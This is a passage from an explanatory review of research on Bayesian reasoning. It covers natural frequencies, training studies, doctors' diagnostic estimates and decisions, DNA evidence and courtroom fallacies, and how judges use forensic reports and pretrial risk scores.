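Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people get the plain problem wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, suspected that many of them turn the counts back into percentages. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in natural frequencies and one in probabilities, and asked them to write down their calculations. The natural frequency problem asked for a "proportion", which students could give as a count or a percentage. The other problem asked for a probability but mentioned a sample of 10,000 or 100,000 people, so students could still work with counts.

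Students converted the counts into probabilities in 49% of the problems stated in natural frequencies. Only 18% of the problems stated in probabilities led to the opposite conversion. How students calculated mattered more than what they had read, as the results for one problem, about heroin addiction, show:

| Form of the problem | Calculated with counts | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
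| Natural frequencies | 61% correct | 9% correct |
| Probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

Weber and colleagues attribute the students' use of probabilities to schooling. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and people tend to stick with a method they know even when an easier one is available. Because the students chose their own method, the better reasoners may have preferred counts. There is some evidence against this, since the strongest group in mathematics solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the rest, but used counts no more often. Natural frequencies raised success from 22% to 51% on the heroin problem, but only from 19% to 22% on a problem about drunk drivers.

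Natural frequencies also lose much of their advantage when a problem takes more mental steps to solve. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, success on natural-frequency problems fell from 55% for one-step problems to 10% for four-step problems.

It's less clear who benefits most. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which grids of natural frequencies instead helped patients with poor number skills more than others. The grids may explain the difference, since a patient can count squares without doing arithmetic.

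### Two explanations for the benefit

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about why natural frequencies work. One explanation, the ecological rationality account, is that minds are adapted to counts. For most of human history people learned about risks by meeting cases one after another, and percentages are a recent invention. Some supporters of this account also propose a mental mechanism that evolved to process frequencies. The other explanation, the nested-sets account, is that counts make it easy to see how groups fit inside each other. The 8 women with cancer and a positive result are visibly part of both the 10 with cancer and the 107 with a positive result. On this account, anything else that shows the nesting should work as well.

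The two accounts lead to different predictions, at least in their stronger forms:

| Test | Minds adapted to counts | Visible nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Nested "chances" for one person | Help less than counts | Help as much as counts |
| Realistic pictures of people | Help more than abstract symbols | Help no more than abstract symbols |
| Training with counts or with nested chances | Counts work better | Both work equally well |
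| Skill at analytical thinking | Matters little | Matters |

Two studies disagree on whether people reason as well with chances as with natural frequencies, which are counts of people. A statement of chances describes one person, for example "she has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and in 8 of those 10 she tests positive". The arithmetic is the same in both formats. Girotto and Gonzalez found in 2001 that people did about as well with chances as with counts. In a 2008 study by Brase, people did better with counts, and those who thought of the chances as counts did better than those who didn't.

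The other tests mostly favour showing how the groups nest within one another. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews two experiments in which more realistic icons brought no improvement. Diagrams helped only when they clarified relationships between the groups that the text left unclear. The paper also reviews a training study in which students learned with either chances or frequencies, and both groups had diagrams. Between 64% and 74% answered correctly afterwards, and about 55% did a week later. The results were five times more likely if the two kinds of training were equally good than if they differed, which is moderate evidence that frequencies have no special advantage in teaching.

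Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer reasoned in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* that analytical thinking should matter if people have to work out how the sets are nested, and matter less if they process frequencies automatically. They found that differences in how people think predict success. Brase, who favours the ecological account, replies that these abilities help people turn a written problem into counts in their heads. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test, because it can then explain success both by people who think analytically and by people who don't.

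The evidence is therefore against a mechanism that works only on counts. It is much less of a problem for Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original argument, which was partly that natural frequencies need less calculation, a point supporters of both accounts now accept. In practice, percentages can also work if a diagram shows the structure. Fenwick and colleagues cite a study of advanced medical students who solved 73% of problems using a tree diagram with probabilities and 80% using one with natural frequencies. Those diagrams already contained all the figures, though, so the students had to find the right ones rather than calculate them.

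### Two positive tests in a row

Natural frequencies are less convenient when a patient takes a second test. Likelihood ratios should be easier, because each new result needs only one more multiplication. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two formats in a trial with preregistered hypotheses. In random order, 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz worked with both formats.

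The problem concerned a virus carried by 10 people in 1,000. In natural frequencies, 8 of the 10 infected people and 95 of the 990 others test positive, so 8 of 103 positives are correct. For a second positive, the student has to convert these frequencies to percentages, then take 80% of the 8 infected people and 9.6% of the 95 others. That leaves about 6 infected people among 15 with two positives. In the other format, the odds start at 10 to 990 and each positive result multiplies them by 8, giving 80 to 990 and then 640 to 990. Both methods put the chance of infection after two positives at about 40%.

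| Correct answers among 329 students | Natural frequencies | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

As Schulz and colleagues had expected, students did better with natural frequencies on the one-test problem and with likelihood ratios on the two-test problem. But success rates on the two-test problem were very low, with 16 students solving it using natural frequencies and 35 using likelihood ratios. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the two-test problem. With likelihood ratios, 29 of 71 did. In both formats, the most common mistake on the two-test problem was to repeat the one-test answer.

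The comparison also somewhat favoured likelihood ratios because students could leave their answers as odds, and someone who correctly writes "640 to 990" may not realise that this means 39%. Students found likelihood ratios harder to understand, yet rated the same test as more accurate when it was described that way. A format that makes a test look better than it is could cause problems outside the classroom, even if it makes the arithmetic easier.

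A writer can spare the reader the extra steps by working out the counts in advance. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* starts from 10,000 women, of whom 80 with cancer and 950 without it have a positive mammogram. If a second test has the same accuracy, about 64 of the women with cancer and 91 of those without it test positive again, so 64 of the 155 have cancer. Given those two counts, the reader again only has to add and divide. Both this calculation and the one in the trial assume that the two tests make independent errors, but the bowel cancer data in the first section show that this is not always true.

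### Training and how long it lasts

Most test reports don't use natural frequencies, so doctors would need to learn to convert the figures themselves. The 160 gynaecologists from the previous section did this in a short training session. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% chose the right answer to the mammogram problem before the session and 87% did afterwards. Because this compares the same doctors before and after one session, it can't show how much they would have improved from practice or another kind of teaching, or how much they remembered a month later.

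Two older experiments, reviewed by Fenwick and colleagues, compared training in natural frequencies with training in the formula for Bayes' theorem, and followed people for longer. In Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), participants could solve almost none of the problems before training. Right after training, the success rate was about 60% with the formula and 75% to 90% with frequencies. Five weeks later, the formula group fell to around 20%, while the frequency group kept most of its gains. However, when people could earn a reward for doing well, the formula group stayed at about 70%, and some in that group said they had practised. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002) gave medical students a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned frequency trees and 16% of those who had learned the formula answered correctly, compared with 3% or fewer in either group before the class.

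A frequency tree is a diagram that starts with a group such as 1,000 women, splits it into those with and without cancer, and then splits each branch by test result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, randomly assigned 231 students at two South Korean medical schools to a 15-minute video about either frequency trees or the conditional probability formula. The students answered multiple-choice questions about positive and negative predictive values before the video, right after it and a month later.

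| Average share correct | Frequency trees | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Right after | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| One month later | 72.4% | 68.1% |

The two videos worked about equally well, and after a month neither group did clearly better than at the start. The follow-up questions were different and students answered them at home, so some of the fall in scores may reflect less effort rather than forgetting. About a quarter of the students didn't answer any of them.

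Trees may have done no better than the formula here because the students were unusually good to begin with, and more than half got both of the first questions right. The formula video also explained its terms with a table of counts, so both groups saw frequencies. Kim and colleagues did find a difference among students who had never had a class on test accuracy. A month later, those who had learned trees scored 74.9% and those who had learned the formula scored 58.7%. But both groups had started at about 69%, so much of the gap comes from the formula group doing worse than before, and neither group's change was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach trees before students get used to the formula, which is reasonable advice but depends on a result from a small subgroup.

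The studies show that gains can last one or two months, mostly in people who could hardly solve the problems before. None followed anyone for a year, and doctors may go much longer than that between their training and a test result they need it to interpret.

Training also seems to carry over to new written problems. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), people who received brief instruction in natural frequencies on a simple problem then solved 73% to 81% of harder ones, with several tests or more than two possible diseases. Schulz's students, who had no such instruction, rarely solved problems with even a second test. A month after training, Kim's students scored 75.5% with trees and 71.4% with the formula on problems about faulty materials and tax returns. But the study had no untrained group and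 didn't test them on such problems beforehand, so these scores don't show that the training helped.

Fenwick and colleagues describe a trial of four computer courses with 515 law and medical students. All four courses improved performance, but students who were already better at mathematics gained more.

### Learning from a run of cases

If minds are adapted to counts from experience, training can provide that experience. In *Does exposure to simulated patient cases improve accuracy*, Armstrong, Spaniol and Persaud (2018) tried this with 50 physicians at a Toronto hospital, 38 of them residents. The physicians learned about three made-up tests for a made-up disease. For each test, they read the figures on one occasion and watched a slideshow of 100 patients on another, in random order. Each slide appeared for three seconds and showed whether a patient had the disease and what the test had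 found. Afterwards the physicians estimated how many positive and negative results were correct.

The slideshow cut the physicians' average error by about half, from 32.6 to 15.9 percentage points for the positive predictive value and from 24.4 to 11.0 for the negative predictive value. They overestimated the positive predictive value much less, and they needed no training in statistics. Earlier experiments with laypeople had found a similar benefit.

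The slideshow was compared with written figures normalised to 100, though, not with natural frequencies. A sensitivity of 83.33%, for example, stood for what the slideshow presented as five sick patients with a positive result and one with a negative. The slideshow therefore changed two things, and Armstrong and colleagues say they can't tell whether watching cases or getting natural counts made the difference. A written statement such as "5 of the 32 people who tested positive had the disease" might have worked even better than the slideshow.

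The method is also hard to use for rare conditions. Six of the 100 simulated patients had the disease. If only 1 person in 1,000 had it, most runs of 100 would contain no sick patients, and a doctor would need to watch about 10,000 slides to see ten sick patients. At three seconds each, this would take more than eight hours. Ordinary practice is a poor substitute, because doctors often never learn whether a patient who tested negative was healthy, whereas the slides always showed this.

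### From estimates to treatment

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's estimates of the chance of disease, but a better estimate helps a patient mainly if it leads to a better decision. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) studied both estimates and decisions in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*. They recruited 874 doctors, most of them in Britain, through an online network and described a woman with a 50% chance of having an invented disease, Green syndrome, who then tested positive on a blood test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The doctors estimated her chance of having the disease and chose whether to treat her, leave her untreated or order a brain biopsy.

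All the doctors read a short text with the sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios. One group also got a nomogram, a chart on which the reader draws a line from the chance of disease before the test, through the likelihood ratio, to the chance afterwards. A second group got a graph that shows the chance after the test, with separate curves for positive and negative results. A third got a frequency tree for 1,000 patients, and the fourth got only the text.

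| | Correct estimate | Would treat |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and graph | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Text and frequency tree | 35.3% | 64.3% |

The correct answer is 86%. The arithmetic is simple, since the odds before the test are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 6, which makes the odds afterwards 6 to 1. Only about one in eight doctors given the text alone answered correctly. The tree made the problem easier, and 84% of the doctors who had it correctly said that 300 patients with a positive result had the disease. But most of them failed at the last step, which was to add the 50 false positives shown in the tree and divide 300 by the total of 350.

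Doctors who saw the graph or the tree were more willing to treat, by about nine percentage points in each case, though the difference for the tree could just about be due to chance. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' estimates, the graph's effect disappeared and the tree's shrank, which suggests that the pictures changed decisions by changing estimates. This part of the analysis is weaker than the rest because the trial randomised only the pictures, not the estimates.

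The case had no agreed right choice, so more treatment was not necessarily better. At odds of 6 to 1 in favour of disease, treating is better than doing nothing unless its harm to a healthy patient is more than six times its benefit to a sick one. But the doctors could also order a biopsy, which would nearly settle the diagnosis at some risk to the patient. Whether a clearer picture leads to more treatment also depends on the base rate. These doctors tended to put the chance of disease too low, so a clearer picture raised their estimates and made them readier to treat. In mass screening, doctors usually put it too high, so the same picture should make them more cautious.

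Green syndrome is fictional, and doctors may choose differently when they are responsible for a patient and have to explain the decision to her. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues found six earlier trials of presentation formats, but only one looked mainly at care rather than estimates, and it tested written definitions of sensitivity and specificity without pictures. None of the trials described here measured outcomes in real patients, so it remains unknown whether clearer figures would prevent needless treatment or missed diagnoses.

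## Experiments with judges, lawyers and jurors

When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, the match resembles a positive screening test in which the condition is being the source of the trace. The University of Washington's *Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics* compares it to a positive result for a rare disease. Coincidence is one cause of false positives, and the random-match probability is the chance that someone who isn't the source would match anyway. The base rate is the chance that the suspect is the source, based on the other evidence alone.

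Suppose 500,000 people in a city could have left the trace, and 1 person in 10,000 has the same DNA profile. About 50 people besides the source would match. If the police have no other evidence against a man who matches, the chance that he is the source is about 1 in 51, or 2%. But if other evidence had already put the chance at 20%, the odds before the match would be 1 to 4. The match has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, so it would raise the odds to 2,500 to 1, and he would almost certainly be the source.

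The person who is the source of a DNA trace may still be innocent. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) point out in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* that people leave DNA in places for ordinary reasons, and that someone else can plant it.

### The prosecutor's and defence attorney's fallacies

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named two mistakes that people make with statistical evidence. One of them, the prosecutor's fallacy, is the courtroom form of the inverse fallacy. People who commit it mistake the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. An experienced prosecutor told Thompson and Schumann that if a suspect shares the culprit's blood type and 10% of people have that type, the suspect is 90% likely to be guilty. Defence attorneys have also used this reasoning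 to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

The opposite mistake, called the defence attorney's fallacy, is to treat a match as irrelevant because many other people would match too. In the city of 500,000, a lawyer might say that the match proves nothing because 50 others share the profile. The count is right, but the match has ruled out nearly everyone else in the city, and the police probably have no reason to suspect any of the other 50.

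| Chance that the suspect is the source | No other evidence | Other evidence makes it 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 0.0002% | 20% |
| After the match, correctly | 2% | 99.96% |
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy | 0.0002% | 20% |

The prosecutor's fallacy does serious harm when there is no other evidence, but almost none when there is a fair amount. The defence attorney's fallacy does more harm when there is a fair amount of other evidence.

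Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a written case about a masked man who robbed a liquor store. The police had arrested someone nearby who fitted the clerk's description, and the students put his chance of guilt at 25% on average. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of his hair matching if he were innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

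| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 22% | 4% |
| Kept their first estimate (defence attorney's fallacy) | 8% | 17% |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The wording clearly affected how often students committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but the difference for the defense attorney's fallacy could be due to chance. A student's estimate is also a rough guide to whether she reasoned fallaciously. A student who began at 50% would be right to answer 98%, and one who didn't change her estimate may have distrusted hair comparison.

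Most students gave the hair too little weight. If they had applied Bayes' theorem to their own first estimates, their final estimates would have averaged 93%, but the actual average was 63%. A second experiment, with 73 students, gave the same result. In its scenario, a detective thought a suspect was 10% likely to be guilty, then learned that the suspect and the killer shared a blood type found in 1 person in 100. The correct estimate is 92%, but the students' average was 28%. The students had also read an argument for each fallacy. Fifty accepted the defence's argument, 21 accepted the prosecution's, and 16 rejected both.

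Doctors in the surveys mostly erred in the other direction, perhaps because they usually read about rare diseases, while the students had a plausible suspect and strong evidence.

### Laboratory error

A false match can result from coincidence or from a laboratory mixing up or contaminating samples. Experts used to testify that false positives in DNA testing were impossible. In *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA*, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken reject that claim and argue that even a small chance of error can matter a great deal.

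Let r be the random-match probability and e the chance that the laboratory reports a match between two profiles that differ. A suspect who isn't the source can match by coincidence, with probability r. If he doesn't, the laboratory can still report a match by mistake, with probability e × (1 − r). Assuming that the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is

1 / (r + e × (1 − r))

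| Random-match probability | Likelihood ratio with no laboratory error | With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Once the laboratory error rate is much larger than the random-match probability, a rarer profile is hardly stronger evidence. A juror who hears "one in a billion" is hearing the probability of a coincidental match, which is less likely than a false match caused by laboratory error. The error rate for a particular case is hard to know because laboratories and their methods differ. A second laboratory can catch some errors by repeating the test, but not if the sample was already contaminated when it arrived.

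Learning a forensic method's error rate can change people's verdicts. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave written testimony to 897 online mock jurors. A stated error rate made the jurors less likely to convict on fingerprint evidence, but it made no clear difference for voice comparison, which they trusted less to begin with. Perhaps they had assumed that fingerprint examiners don't make mistakes but already expected voice analysts to make some.

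### How the wording of a match changes verdicts

Jonathan Koehler gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA evidence in different wording, according to Times Higher Education. He found that 56% of jurors thought the suspect was 99% likely to be the source when the wording stressed his small chance of matching by coincidence, such as 0.1%. Only 10% thought so when it stressed how many other people would match, such as 1 in 1,000.

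Jurors may not think of the other people who would match unless someone mentions them. In another of Koehler's studies, which Lindsey and colleagues cite, people had to say how many residents of a city of 500,000 would match if the rate was 1 in 1,000. Of those given the rate as a frequency, 61% correctly answered 500, compared with 42% of those given it as a probability.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether natural frequencies would help 127 advanced law students and 27 jurists in Germany interpret DNA evidence. *Communicating Statistical Information* (Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues, 2000) describes the jurists as professionals who would soon qualify as judges. Everyone read two realistic rape case files, one with the DNA figures as probabilities and the other with them as natural frequencies. In the frequency version, 10 million men fitted the description of the attacker, about 10 of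 them had the DNA profile, and about 100 others would match through laboratory error. With about 110 matching men, the match alone gives a 9% chance that the defendant has the profile and a 0.9% chance that he is the source.

| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, jurists | 13% | 68% |
| Correct answers, law students | under 1% | 44% |
| Guilty verdicts, jurists | 45% | 32% |
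| Guilty verdicts, law students | 55% | 33% |

When the evidence was presented as probabilities, between 50% and 60% of the answers came from subtracting the profile's frequency from 100%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Presenting it as natural frequencies greatly improved the answers and reduced guilty verdicts. The evidence for the reduction in guilty verdicts is stronger for the students, because the difference among the 27 jurists was only three or four verdicts.

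David Kaye, the journal's editor, objected in his introduction to the article by Lindsey and colleagues that the frequency version gave readers the numbers of true and false matches in the population, so they only had to add and divide. The experiment therefore can't show whether just replacing "0.0001%" with "1 in a million" would have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether fewer guilty verdicts meant better ones. The answer of 0.9% depends on treating all 10 million men as equally likely suspects, but in one of the two files the victim had identified the defendant before the DNA test, though not with complete certainty. If a juror thought this made him just 1% likely to be the source, the match would raise that to 99.9% with the error rate in the version above, or to 77% with the rate of about 0.3% that Hoffrage and colleagues give for the experiment. A juror who acquitted because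 109 other men would match may have committed the defence attorney's fallacy.

In the other file, the police had found the defendant by searching a DNA databank and had little other evidence against him. This should have made a conviction much harder to justify, yet the verdicts in the two cases did not differ significantly. The participants were more sensitive to the format of the figures than to the other evidence.

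A databank search is a form of mass screening, and experts disagree about how to report the result. Lindsey and colleagues recommend multiplying the random-match probability by the number of profiles in the databank. Kaye replied that this is badly wrong if the question is whether the defendant is the source. Multiplying instead gives roughly the chance that a search will find some innocent person. If only one man in the databank matches, the search has also ruled out everyone else in it, which slightly strengthens the evidence against him. The case is weak because there is no other evidence, and the juror should allow for that in the base rate.

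### How well judges understand forensic reports

In 1993 the US Supreme Court told judges to consider a technique's "known or potential rate of error" before admitting scientific evidence. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state court judges about this and other criteria. Most supported their role in keeping out bad science, but only 4% gave an answer that clearly showed they understood what an error rate was. Some of the others may have understood more than their answers showed.

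Dutch researchers have tested whether judges can interpret forensic reports. Forensic experts there used to write that a suspect's shoe had "very probably" left a print. Their analysis alone couldn't support such a claim about the print's source. The Netherlands Forensic Institute has increasingly replaced these statements with likelihood ratios, usually expressed in words. An expert now writes that the findings are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if some other shoe did.

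In *Bijkans begrepen?* (de Keijser, Elffers and colleagues, 2009), 118 criminal judges, 69 defence lawyers and 99 of the institute's staff read two such reports and answered seven questions about their meaning. The judges and lawyers averaged 4.3 correct answers and the staff 5.2. The prosecutor's fallacy was common, even though the new wording was meant to prevent it. Participants generally believed they understood the reports well, which makes it less likely that a confused judge would ask the expert for help. De Keijser and colleagues called the results worrying but stressed that they had not studied how often a misreading changes a verdict.

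A later survey found somewhat better understanding. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, 269 judges, prosecutors, lawyers, detectives and crime scene investigators assessed 768 fingerprint reports and got about a quarter of the questions wrong. The two studies used different questions and participants, so they can't show that understanding has improved over time.

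Judges also need to notice when an expert makes a mistake. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation* (De Roo, Stevens and de Poot, 2025), 71 judges, 48 defence lawyers and 14 prosecutors each read one sound report and one unsound report. The unsound reports contained three unsupported claims and two instances of the prosecutor's fallacy.

| | Sound report | Unsound report |
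|---|---|---|
| Rated reliable or very reliable | 50% | 44% |
| Rated unreliable or very unreliable | 22% | 32% |
| Reader commented on faulty reasoning | 15% | 32% |

The average ratings did not differ significantly. Only 7 of the 133 participants pointed out the prosecutor's fallacy. The researchers had asked them only to explain whether the report incriminated the defendant, not to look for errors, so a few more may have noticed the fallacy without mentioning it. The comments suggest that some readers sensed a problem but couldn't identify it.

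Participants who remembered seeing the Netherlands Forensic Institute's logo trusted an unsound report more than those who remembered seeing an invented institute's logo. People with more years in criminal law rated both sound and unsound reports as more reliable, and courses in Bayesian statistics made no clear difference. All the reports presented evidence of the same strength, a likelihood ratio of 100, which some participants called high and others low.

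In *Kansoordelen door deskundigen*, Prakken blames such misunderstandings on both judges, who often don't know Bayesian probability, and experts, who often write as if judges did. He recommends that experts change how they report and that judges change how they explain their decisions.

### Predictions of violence and flight

A forensic match concerns a past event, but judges also have to decide whether someone is likely to be violent or to miss a court date. Whether they act on that risk depends on their action threshold. In *Judicial Decision Thresholds for Violence Risk Management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked a small group of judges for their thresholds. The judges saw five risk classes, in which 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76% of patients would become violent, and chose the lowest class for which they would order a short compulsory stay in a psychiatric hospital.

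The most common choice was 26%. The threshold formula in the first section implies that a judge who detains at 26% values preventing violence by a dangerous patient at least 2.8 times as much as avoiding the detention of a harmless one. Since there was no class between 8% and 26%, the judge's real threshold could be anywhere in that range, and the ratio could be as high as 11.5. At 26%, about three of every four people detained would not have been violent. A judge might accept that for a short hospital stay but not for months in jail before a trial.

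Judges can apply such a threshold only if they know what a risk label means. *Het onzekere risico en de beslissing van de rechter* (De Keijser and van Wingerden, 2025) argues that Dutch judges often don't know this, because the reports they receive rarely give the tool's error rates. It cites an international meta-analysis in which 41% of the people classed as high risk went on to reoffend. A judge with a 26% threshold could still choose to detain someone in that group. But the judge would be wrong to take "high risk" to mean that the person will probably reoffend, because 59% of the group did not.

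They also give an example of a tool that labels as high risk 70% of future reoffenders and 60% of those who don't reoffend. The likelihood ratio is only 1.17, so the label is very weak evidence that a person will reoffend. The 70% figure alone makes the tool seem more useful than it is.

Even when the risk figure is clear, its wording can affect decisions. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, 21% refused, compared with 41% when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. With DNA evidence, counts had the opposite effect and made people more lenient. A count probably makes readers picture the people in it, who were innocent matches in the DNA cases and violent patients in this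 study. Natural frequencies may make the arithmetic easier, but they can also influence the decision.

Wording doesn't always matter, however. In a study described by Policy Research Associates, Samantha Zottola and Kamiya Stewart showed court officials the results of pretrial risk assessments in different formats. The format made no difference to whether the officials would release the defendant. This may be because their decisions didn't consistently follow the assessments in any case, particularly when the defendant was Black.

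### Eight judges and an explained risk score

Another approach is to show judges how a risk score would change if the facts were slightly different. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight sitting judges from two American states, all in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts, including age and criminal record, to score a defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. A table then turns the scores into a recommendation about release.

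The judges thought aloud while they decided on invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. After each decision, they saw an explanation listing single changes to the defendant's record, such as one fewer missed court date, that would have led to a different recommendation. If a small change makes a large difference, the recommendation is fragile and the judge might want to rely on it less. The explanation gives the judge information about the tool but adds nothing to the defendant's record.

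At first the judges thought the record had really changed. One was confused to see changes that would make the recommendation stricter next to others that would make it more lenient, and asked which set applied. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, and their decisions stayed the same.

After the first four interviews, Yacoby and colleagues added a live presentation on how a judge might use the explanations. Nearly all of the other four judges could then correctly say what the explanations meant, but they still didn't use them. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if he had a different past. The judges' reactions were strikingly consistent, but the study included only eight judges, who completed 4.4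 cases each on average, so it can't show how common this reaction is. It does suggest that understanding an explanation isn't enough to make a judge use it.

One judge did describe a possible use. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would question the tool's calculations.

### Sitting judges, stand-ins and written cases

Most of the evidence from sitting judges concerns what they understand. The surveys by Gatowski, de Keijser and de Roo included sitting judges, as did the fingerprint study. The judges in Monahan and Silver's study stated a threshold. Only Yacoby's judges decided the same cases before and after seeing new information. The evidence that wording changes verdicts comes from mock jurors, law students and jurists who were not yet judges, and Slovic's participants were clinicians. It is therefore plausible but unproven that clearer figures would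 change experienced judges' verdicts.

All of these studies used written cases or interviews, which leave out much of what happens in court. A lawyer can cross-examine the expert, and a judge can ask what a phrase means. Jurors discuss the evidence before they vote, so a juror who understands the figures might correct the others, or a confident juror who misunderstands them might mislead the rest. Thompson and Schumann's second experiment included opposing arguments, but the students read them alone and could not question anyone. The students also estimated how likely guilt was, but did not have to decide whether it was proved beyond reasonable doubt.

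People who read a written case also can't ask for more information, as a judge at a hearing can. The judge who saw a use for Yacoby's explanations was thinking of such questions. If a recommendation was based mainly on an old missed court date, the judge could ask the lawyers whether the defendant had since been through treatment and changed his life.

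## Interviews with clinicians and judges

Most of the studies described so far gave people a problem and checked their answers. Interviewers instead ask people what they do with results at work and why, which can reveal reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. A judge may understand a risk score and still disregard it because she fears bad press if she releases someone who then commits a crime.

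Most of the interviews with judges concern American pretrial hearings. Within days of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial in jail or go home, with or without conditions. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges who handled such hearings there. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, defence lawyers and prosecutors, and observed one of the courts for 50 hours.

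### Selective use of risk scores

Hearings in these courts typically lasted about five minutes. A pretrial officer presented the defendant's risk score, the lawyers spoke, and the judge decided. The scores were advisory. Many judges welcomed them in some cases and dismissed them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do only one or the other.

One judge routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high. Her example was a 62-year-old man caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She also dismissed scores she thought were too low, because the tool left out juvenile records, victims and weapons. Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched her interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing his client's low score. She ordered the man detained because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

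Other judges had different rules. One paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Another followed the score for anyone who was going to be released without bail anyway, but otherwise treated it as a guide that sometimes had to be overridden.

A judge can be right to override a score. The score reflects only the facts that its designers chose, so a judge who knows that a weapon was involved, for example, has evidence that the score lacks. But judges rarely find out whether the facts they add predict anything. They also choose when to look for such facts, and a judge who looks only when she dislikes the score will move her decisions towards her first impression, even if every reason she finds is fair.

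Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so in a punitive direction. The judge in the crack case rejected a score for being too harsh. Another admitted to citing the score to justify setting bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a survey of 137 judges in 37 states, who were more favourable to using risk assessment to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones. That survey was about sentencing and its sample wasn't representative, so it doesn't refute Esthappan. But Esthappan didn't systematically compare scores with decisions, and the interviews alone can't show whether selective use makes decisions harsher or more lenient overall.

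### Scores that confirm a judge's view

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. This is the nine-fact tool that Yacoby's judges used. They don't say how many judges they interviewed. All the judges saw some value in the tool. The most enthusiastic tended to say that it confirmed decisions they had already reached, and they recommended it mainly for younger and less experienced colleagues. One called it fantastic for judges who lack the confidence to look deeper, but felt no need to rely on it himself.

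Such agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. These judges liked the tool because it used the facts they already looked for, such as missed court dates, violent charges and recent convictions. A score calculated from the same facts will often match their own assessment, just as the second bowel cancer test in the first section repeated many of the first test's errors. The tool might still help by weighing those facts more consistently than a busy judge can, but only if it changes some decisions. A judge who cites the score when it matches her view and overrides it when it doesn't would have made the same decisions without it.

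According to Esthappan, an earlier survey by DeMichele's team found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. A judge who ignores the tool but usually reaches the same conclusion would also give these answers, so these figures don't show whether judges used it. The gap between the two figures suggests that some judges follow recommendations they don't fully agree with, though only 42 judges took part.

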